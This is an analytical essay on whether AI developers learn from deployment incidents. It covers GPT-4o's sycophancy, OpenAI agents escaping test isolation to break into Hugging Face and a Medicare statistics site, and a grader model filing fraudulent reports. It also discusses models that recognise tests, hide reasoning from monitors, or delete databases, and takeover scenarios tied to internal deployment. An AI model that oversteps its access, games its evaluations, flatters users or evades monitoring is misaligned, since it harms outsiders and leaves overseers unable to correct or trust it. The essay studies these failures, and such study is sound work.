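Incident counts can't show whether a company fixed a fault or whether the fault came back. That requires following individual failures, and companies seldom publish enough information to do so. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. In those five, the companies promised to learn and improve, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently.

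A company may repair a fault without announcing it, so these figures don't measure how many repairs companies make. Other developers also can't learn from unannounced repairs. A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation.

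A few fuller accounts, mostly from OpenAI, help test whether developers correct the problems they notice, whether the corrections last, whether harm moves elsewhere, and whether developers could have learned the same things without a public release.

### Misuse that OpenAI didn't expect

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in a private trial. It worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads disinformation. People running earlier operations had written long misleading articles, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once.

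OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of users who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies. The length limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI redirected its monitoring towards the misuse it was seeing and built software to detect hateful, violent and sexual text. It also used this software to clean the training data for later models.

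This is good evidence for learning by use. OpenAI had studied misuse since 2018 and still ranked the dangers wrongly. But it discovered its mistake about length limits through a pilot study of longer texts, without needing a general release, and access to GPT-3 was behind a waiting list for most of the period. OpenAI also ran GPT-3 on its own computers, so it could see what people were doing, which it couldn't do with downloaded copies of GPT-2.

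OpenAI didn't publish how common each kind of misuse was before and after the changes, so its account shows that the company corrected its priorities, but not that misuse fell. A spammer who lost access to GPT-3 could also go back to writing spam by hand.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began praising users excessively and endorsing their bad ideas. Users noticed quickly, and three days later the company started withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

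The withdrawal was fast and complete, unlike most of the repairs in medicine or aviation. However, some of OpenAI's testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard tests and a small trial with users had gone well. A laboratory test for flattery could have caught the fault, but the company had none. It promised afterwards to introduce one.

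In this case, learning from users was also part of the cause. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, describe how something similar can happen even if a company never trains on ratings. People publish the chatbot answers they like and discard the rest, and developers later collect text from the web to train the next model. The researchers prove that training only on the answers people keep pushes a model in the same direction as training it with explicit rewards:

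direction of change = average of R × (the change that makes an answer more likely)

The reward, R, is 1 if a user keeps the answer and 0 if not. Users in effect set the reward without knowing it, and the developer may not know what they are rewarding.

To test the mechanism, the researchers gave a small model 1,000 planning puzzles of each of three kinds and trained the next version on its correct solutions. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many puzzles of two kinds and five times as many of the third. A computer program selected only correct solutions, but real users may keep answers for other reasons.

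Suppose a chatbot flatters users in half its answers, and users keep 60% of the flattering answers but only 40% of the frank ones. If each new model copies the mix of answers that users kept from the last one, the first new model flatters 60% of the time, the second 69% and the fifth 88%. Developers also filter their data and train against flattery, so the real effect could be much smaller, and this hypothetical example can't show how large it is. But experience with one model can make the next one worse as well as better.

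### Users in distress

Flattery can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how a long exchange with the chatbot drew one user into delusions. The researcher, Steven Adler, co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. The percentages come from OpenAI's own assessments of answers, which don't show what happened to the users.

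*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to search real conversations for ones in which a user's mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The results also suggested that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o and handled prohibited requests better, which fits with other signs that GPT-5 had become better at recognising distress.

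Sheahan doesn't report how large these improvements were. The method can also miss harm from flattery, because although someone whose mood is getting worse may be easy to find, a user who is delighted to hear that he has made a great discovery may show no unhappiness for weeks.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it was less warm, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Sheahan also found that GPT-5's failures more often involved its tone. The two models differed in many ways, so the complaints weren't only about flattery. But a company that fixes a problem by removing something its customers enjoy may have to either undo the fix or lose customers.

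Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people. The lawsuits don't prove that the repairs failed, because a case can reach court long after the conversations it concerns.

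Mengesha and colleagues' rough estimates for all chatbots are more useful for judging the trend. If the estimates are right, the failure rate in conversations about suicide or self-harm fell in 2025 while the number of failures rose. That would mean developers were correcting the fault but more people were still encountering it.

### A known mistake with larger consequences

In one failure Sheahan describes, a user asked ChatGPT for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, but the chatbot didn't ask what the user meant. It wrote a program that removed entire rows, and the user lost all the data.

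In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model deleted users' files and entire databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage. According to the same summary, OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. So the company had known about this general kind of mistake for at least half a year from experience with real users, and a later model still made it.

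In the first case, the user had to run the program, and a careful user might have read it or made a backup first, whereas in the second the model did the deleting itself. As companies give models more power to act, a mistake that used to waste someone's afternoon can destroy a firm's records. The damage could therefore grow even if each new model made the mistake less often.

### Agents that left their tests

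The most detailed accounts of how developers fixed failures concern AI agents at OpenAI. Most of these failures happened during training or testing, before any release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known case. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep offline and apart from one another found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. One team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who would later handle the security response didn't realise what it meant.

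On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, security staff closed a route they knew about and then rebuilt the service. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to leave messages and get online. Within days they had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to their test questions. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

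The fix was short-lived partly because it didn't remove the reason for the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Blocking one route to outside help was a bit like making one brand of oxycodone pill hard to crush, because the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and other routes within reach.

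OpenAI had learned how to protect its customers, but it ran these tests without two of its better safeguards. The first was the set of instructions and controls that comes with its products, which made this kind of intrusion more than 100 times less likely when the company tested them afterwards. The second was software that monitors what models write while reasoning. According to OpenAI, the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

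OpenAI has since required such monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also changing how it scores models to give them credit for reporting that a task is broken or impossible. This change addresses the reason for the models' behaviour as well as the way they carried it out, so it is more likely to last.

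### Months of delay

Another OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It obtained some data that wasn't public, though OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching billions of past training and test runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 29 days after that.

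The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the breach. Throughout this period, the agency's website had a security hole that any other attacker could have used. If OpenAI had found and reported the breach within a day, the agency could have closed the hole in June.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. His government now plans an AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report security incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As with Cruise, a company's slow or incomplete reporting led a government to start changing its rules.

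Outsiders uncovered at least one case before OpenAI disclosed it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by the company's agents on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then admitted that it hadn't made the episode public and promised rules for disclosing such cases. It released the first six reports under those rules later in September, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

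By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The table compares four events.

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI recognised it | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the Medicare statistics website | 19 June | by 12 August | 11 September |
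| Spent someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | mid-October |
| Broke into Hugging Face | from 10 July | 20 July | by 16 July (OpenAI's part on 21 July) |
| Tried to submit false reports on a test | 6 October | by 16 October | by 16 October |

OpenAI says it has cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, tightened security and extended its monitoring. The concentration of incidents in May and June may not show that these repairs, made after July, worked. If the company takes two or three months to find an incident, by mid-October it would have found few from August and September, and the list would look much the same whether or not the repairs had worked.

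The October case gives a little evidence for both answers. A model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation, so the summer's changes didn't end misbehaviour. But OpenAI found and published this case within ten days, while most of the earlier ones took months. Faster detection would also increase the number of known cases, at least for a while.

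An automated grader may also have contributed to the earlier incidents. In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program rewards cheating it fails to detect, which makes such cheating more likely. A developer that misses failures during training may therefore be training the model to repeat them.

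### The same kind of accident elsewhere

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began a hacking test with the internet connected and some safety filters off. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts, according to the institute's technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). As far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed.

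Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the best-known actions, trying to get malicious code into a real software project and creating fake identities to help. The project's developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The model wasn't generally available, and customers with access used it under different conditions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three more intrusions, during tests set up by an outside company in which the models had internet access by mistake. Anthropic later raised the count to four and explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection. In a scan of past transcripts, Claude reviewed 9.2 million that an earlier stage had flagged. The scan found no other cases as serious.

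The institute had only four days to learn from OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI's experience with unintended access may not have seemed relevant because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Still, three organisations had similar accidents within months, and each began searching its own past tests afterwards or as part of the same response. The institute scanned about 40,000 transcripts and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, two improvements OpenAI also made. If one organisation had found the problem in May and published it, the others could have made those changes before their own tests.

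The institute then replayed the scenario with other models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose an old model attacks in 30% of runs and never mentions a test, while a new one attacks in 10% and, in another 60%, says it is being tested and behaves well. All the new model's attacks fall in the remaining 40% of runs, where its attack rate is 25%. In real use, where nothing suggests a test, the attack rate could therefore fall from 30% only to 25%.

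However, the institute also found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real and unrelated person didn't reduce its attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Its belief about whether the situation was real apparently made little difference. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had at first been unsure when the model understood that its actions were real. Newer models may behave differently, but only evidence from real use, or from tests they can't recognise, would show whether they do.

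### Whether a repair carries over to new situations

Training a model to stop doing something has less predictable effects than correcting a line of code, because the model may learn to stop only in situations that resemble the training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice was very different from the situations in the test. Training on documents that explained Anthropic's principles and the reasons for them also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

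After an incident, the most obvious repair is to train the model on similar cases, but this kind of training carried over least to new situations. Developers get more from an incident if they work out what the model should have understood and teach it that. Even this has limits. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

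*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracked repairs made outside the model, such as written rules and automatic checks. It recorded 118 failures over six weeks as three AI tools worked on one person's private collection of documents and scripts. Of these, 39 came back after a repair, 8 didn't, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown. Failures came back in 83% of the known outcomes, but this overstates the true share because a single repeat was enough to show that a failure had come back, while a repair counted as successful only after at least a week without a repeat.

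The largest group of failures involved outdated documents. Each new check stopped one form of the problem, but another appeared within one to nine days. Some repairs also caused problems elsewhere. A program meant to keep file copies in sync disrupted the agents' work, and an agent that removed a personal identifier from one file wrote that identifier into the change log.

The study also replayed five old failures on a newer model, with and without their repairs. The model completed four of the tasks. In one of them, an automatic check was clearly still needed. The failure happened in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two runs with it. In the other three, the failure didn't happen even without the repair. Better models may have removed those faults, just as better aircraft, rather than lessons from crashes, may explain part of aviation's progress. But two of the replays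 never triggered the repair they were meant to test, and most used different models from those that had failed.

A written rule against overestimating how long a task would take made no difference on an older model, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. The sample is tiny and comes from a single user who designed, repaired and studied the system alone. But the results fit OpenAI's experience in July that a repair is fragile if it depends on an agent not finding another way.

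### Where blocked misuse goes

When a company closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can open another one, use a rival's model or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that some of the groups it had banned used several AI models. Substitutes are therefore available, but the groups may have used several models from the start rather than switching because of the bans.

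The displaced share of harm depends on how many people switch and how much the substitute helps them. Suppose a company bans 100 fraudsters, and 70 of them move to an open-weight model that is 80% as useful for fraud. The displaced share is 56%, so the ban prevents 44% of the harm. If open-weight models become just as useful, the displaced share rises to 70%. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match its own models' hacking abilities.

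No one has measured this share well, partly because the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see how people use it. Researchers traced the effects of the OxyContin reformulation through death records, which covered every drug. The nearest equivalent for AI-assisted fraud would be a count of victims that also recorded which model the fraudster used, but victims rarely know this.

Moving elsewhere also takes skill and effort, and evidence from crime prevention suggests that many people don't bother. A teenager who wants to make a fake picture of a classmate may give up if the first app refuses, but a criminal group that earns its living from fraud probably won't.

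### What developers could learn without a release

AI agents can now do some of this repair work in a laboratory. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily). The agents reduced all ten without the public having to encounter them first, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

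This weakens the case for releasing models to find repairs and, to a lesser extent, the case for releasing them to find faults. The agents worked on failures that people had already described and could measure. OpenAI didn't have a test for flattery in April 2025, so such agents would have had no score to improve. A repair that works in a small model also may not work in a large one.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, used incidents from real use to identify which faults to look for and laboratory tests to see which repairs work. They collected 150 incidents from systems that link AI models to databases and other tools, and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure. In about half the incidents, the system kept giving plausible but wrong answers. People took 4.2 days on average to notice such failures, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. In one case, a company's system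 answered from irrelevant documents for nine days until a user complained.

The researchers then built a test system and deliberately caused all 23 kinds of failure in it, 100 times each, with and without various safeguards. This let them try repairs without harming more people. Automatic checks on the quality of answers caught 73% of the silent failures before they would have reached a user. The result comes from one fairly simple system, and live ones may behave differently.

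Other developers could do the same with any fault described in enough detail to reproduce. The five official statements that Richards and colleagues found wouldn't have been enough.

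## Failures that cannot be corrected and the effects of holding models back

When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, people noticed within days, OpenAI went back to the older model, and its engineers worked out what had gone wrong. The seventh premise is that all serious failures will be recoverable in this way. Even thalidomide was recoverable for society as a whole, though not for its victims. An AI system that took control of vital computer networks, or helped someone release an engineered virus, might leave people no chance to recover.

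### When the first failure is the last

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "existential risk" for a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its future. He argued that people learned to cope with wild animals, epidemics and wars by trial and error, which worked because enough people always survived to try again. Nobody can learn that way from an existential disaster, so people would have to foresee it. Wildavsky thought anticipating a danger worked only when people could predict it well. If both are right, the worst dangers require foresight that people don't have.

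Suppose a developer releases 20 models in turn, each with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable failure. The chance of at least one failure is about 18%. If the developer learns enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total chance is only about 2%. But if each model would otherwise be twice as dangerous as the last, the two effects cancel and the total is about 18% again. The developer also has to learn all this from smaller failures, before any unrecoverable one has happened.

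AI safety researcher John Wentworth made a related argument in his 2022 essay "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails". He argued that AI will probably turn out well if developers can see problems and fix them as they go. Disasters are therefore most likely where that process breaks down, and he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on those cases. This is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show how common they are.

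A system that hides its faults is one such case, and it would undermine the first premise, that people notice harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain fault. If the fault would show up in 1% of tests, then 1,000 clean tests reduce that chance to about 1 in 200,000. But if the model misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring, 1,000 clean tests leave the chance at 10%. Releasing the model would reveal the fault only if the model failed to detect monitoring that was in place.

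There are already signs of this problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and the report doesn't say how often this happens, so outsiders can't judge how serious it is.

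A flaw can also look like success, as when ChatGPT's users rated its flattery highly. The developer then rewards the flaw, so more experience makes the system worse.

The next system may differ so much from the last that old lessons no longer apply. For example, a developer that relied on users to check the code a chatbot wrote before running it needs a new safeguard once an agent runs its own code.

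### Whether smaller failures give enough warning

People who favour releasing AI in steps reply that capability also grows in steps. They expect the first model able to cause a catastrophe to be barely able to, so it would probably fail or do limited damage, and people could then respond. This argument has some support from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its agents within about ten days and then extended its monitoring.

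The same events show the limits of such warnings, since the UK AI Security Institute began its own troubled test four days after OpenAI's disclosure. A more capable model might also recognise that a clumsy early attempt would lead people to tighten security, and behave well until it could succeed, leaving no small failure to learn from.

Releasing weak models early also doesn't guarantee that later progress will be gradual. If a company's researchers make a sudden advance, its earlier products won't make that advance any smaller. Developers can also learn from weak models without millions of users, for example by studying how the models work inside.

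One of the main disagreements is therefore about how sudden the change will be. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect it to match human thinking soon but to take much longer to transform the physical world. That would leave time to notice problems and respond. She suggests measuring the speed of change by how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics would make in one year once AI did all the intellectual work, counted in years of progress at the old human pace.

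Progress appears to have sped up recently, at least in AI research itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the evaluation organisation METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range about 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) and security are much better.

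Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards the same findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it down. In a model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, the date when AI outperforms top experts depends on how quickly it learns to judge whether a research result will be useful in the real world, which is hard to check. That date is June 2027 if this judgement improves as fast as AI's other research skills, and February 2029 if it improves more slowly. The slower improvement would give people 20 more months in which they could learn from weaker systems.

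### Whether society can absorb the failures

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's potential seriously but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They want a broad set of defences and consider resilience the most neglected. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. On this view, a dangerous model would meet many obstacles outside the laboratory, and society could strengthen them without knowing exactly which model will fail or how. For example, a hospital with paper records and a rehearsed plan can keep treating patients whether a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent has shut down its computers.

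This is a good reply to the claim that safety depends entirely on getting each model right, but it is weaker where organisations adopt AI quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. If an electricity company depends on an AI system and no longer has staff who can do the work by hand, it can't simply switch the system off when it fails.

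Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from agents that act on their own. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian agency's Medicare statistics website through a security hole, and it could have done so even if the agency had never adopted any AI.

### The time needed to learn

Even if every failure is recoverable, people may not learn from it before a much more capable system arrives. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track this for METR with a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a period of T months, it therefore grows by this factor:

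growth = 2^(T / 3.6)

The table applies that pace to some of the delays in earlier cases.

| What took the time | How long | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts withdrawing the flattering update | 3 days | 2% |
| OpenAI recognises the Medicare breach | 54 days | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI makes GPT-4 safer before release | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| People find half of the old OpenBSD holes they eventually reported | 2.6 years | about 400-fold |
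| Half of first safety events on new American drugs have occurred | 4.2 years | about 16,000-fold |

The trend may not last long enough for the last two figures to hold. A model that can do longer tasks may not be more dangerous by the same factor, and a lesson from one model may still apply to a much better one. But the comparison suggests that learning from release works best for faults that people notice within days. If a chatbot harms pupils' education in ways that take three years to appear, its model will be long out of date by then.

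Robert Trager advises that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes. This solves only part of the problem, because smaller steps don't give anyone more time to learn. At METR's pace, a company that releases a model every month increases the time horizon by about 21% each time, while one that releases every six months increases it 3.2-fold. The monthly steps are safer because each new model holds fewer surprises. But if a fault takes six months to find, the first company will have released six more models, and its newest will be as far ahead of the faulty one as the second company's.

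Developers can improve the balance by finding faults faster or by slowing the growth in capability. If the time horizon doubled every 7.2 months, it would grow 1.8-fold during six months of safety work rather than 3.2-fold. AI can speed up the search for faults, for example by reviewing conversations and agents' records.

### What happens when a company keeps a model to itself

A developer may still use a model that is held back from the public. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got access in April, but the public still had no access four months after internal use began. The American government used export controls to delay the release of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and also restricted the release of GPT-5.6.

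*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from about June 2026, argues that delaying public release may do more harm than good if development continues. It describes a takeover in two steps. First, a company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model builds a more capable successor. Then the company releases the successor, which is powerful enough to take over. Although the takeover happens after the release, a safety test just before release would probably come too late if the research model was secretly pursuing the wrong goals, or serving only a few people at the company, because that model would already have shaped the successor's goals.

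The author also thinks that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves the public and most of government unaware of what AI can do, concentrates power in one company, and prevents outside safety researchers from studying the best models or using them in their work. The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. If a model can do nearly all AI research, the author would prefer that the company release it publicly before using it for its own research.

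The most obvious objection is that a public release also gives the model to criminals and terrorists. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term but is less sure that it does over the next one to five years, because a release also helps people build defences. Attackers may have a larger advantage with biological weapons than with cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders.

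According to the essay, the biggest harm from release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research at other companies. Competitors can use a released model in their own research or train their models on its answers. Release might also speed up progress by generating data. The model by ronbodkin draws on Tom Reed's argument that, outside programming, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, holding models back would delay dangerous capabilities as well as the lessons of public use.

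Another objection is that a company could keep a dangerous model internal until it was safe. The author doubts this would work for long, because the model might fake good behaviour, influence the decision about its own release, or escape. Competition might also push the company to release it anyway, or someone might steal it. The author concedes, however, that delaying release could be a useful first step towards slowing development.

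The essay offers these views tentatively. Its case is strongest if the main danger is a takeover that begins inside a company. But keeping a model internal protects nearly everyone who would otherwise be at risk from fraud, bad advice or fake nude pictures.

The incidents of 2026 support the essay's concern about internal use. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare website were running in training or tests, so holding back a release would not have protected either of them.

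Internal use can also produce a lot of experience that hardly anyone examines. OpenAI took 54 days to recognise the Medicare breach, whereas ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery within three days. The comparison is somewhat unfair because users can see flattery but not a break-in. But the public can also complain about a released product without the company's permission.

Outside evaluators can replace some of that scrutiny. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but without that evidence readers must largely trust METR's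 judgement.

### The delays of late 2026

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some people favoured letting customers use such models only through products for specific kinds of work, such as science and mathematics. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

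Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay to training itself. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company had also paused model launches.

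In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that it can be built safely. But he thinks developers need to slow down. He had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that capabilities were growing too fast for risk prevention to keep up.

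Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time these measures would gain.

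| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

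The two superintelligence estimates are Gould and Bostock's, and the others are medians from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. All of them rely on that group's modelling, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. Postponing one training run gains so little because research continues in the meantime. During a waiting period, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But if every model has a waiting period, the delays add up, because each one slows work on the next model.

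In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair if the aim is to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, because 14 days is a small fraction of that time.

The six-week delay was also meant to allow extra security work, which could matter far more than two or three days of slower progress if it stops someone from stealing the model. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the time made a difference. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs.

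A waiting period also helps more if the company has to use it for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum test period before a company uses a new model internally for anything else. The company would file a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor to prove that it later used the version it had tested. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some faults appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents and take longer to find.

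### Four ways to handle a new model

A developer can combine some of these options, for example by using a model internally for a month and then giving it to a few customers.

| Option | What people can learn | Who faces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Unexpected uses, misuse and effects on society | Users and anyone their use affects |
| Staged or vetted access | Faults in a narrower range of uses, and how to defend against attacks | Selected users, and outsiders if the model acts beyond its task |
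| Internal use only | Faults in the company's own work, seen mostly by staff | Staff, and outsiders if agents escape or someone steals the model |
| Slower development | More about existing models before the next arrives | Fewer people face new dangers, but everyone waits longer for benefits |

Full release provides the most varied experience, but how easily a company can reverse it depends on the form of release. If a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it or add safeguards for every user at once. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. People can also retrain them, so OpenAI advises developers to consider, before sharing a model's weights, how a malicious user might modify it. Stolen copies are just as hard to recall, so a company also needs to protect the models it keeps internal from theft.

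Vetted access is a reasonable compromise when a limited group can do most of the learning, as when security experts use a strong hacking model to fix security holes before criminals get a similar one. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that limited access loses most of the benefits of release. This is probably true of benefits that depend on wide experience, such as schools learning to cope with chatbots. Where even vetted access is too risky, OpenAI suggests releasing tools or technologies that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. For example, patients could benefit from a drug designed by a model without anyone outside the company using that model.

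Using a model only inside the company seems the weakest option for learning. It exposes outsiders to some of the most serious failures, relies mainly on people with an interest in the outcome to find those failures, and lets the company keep building more capable systems. It makes more sense as a short stage, with outside evaluators present, before vetted access than as a permanent arrangement.

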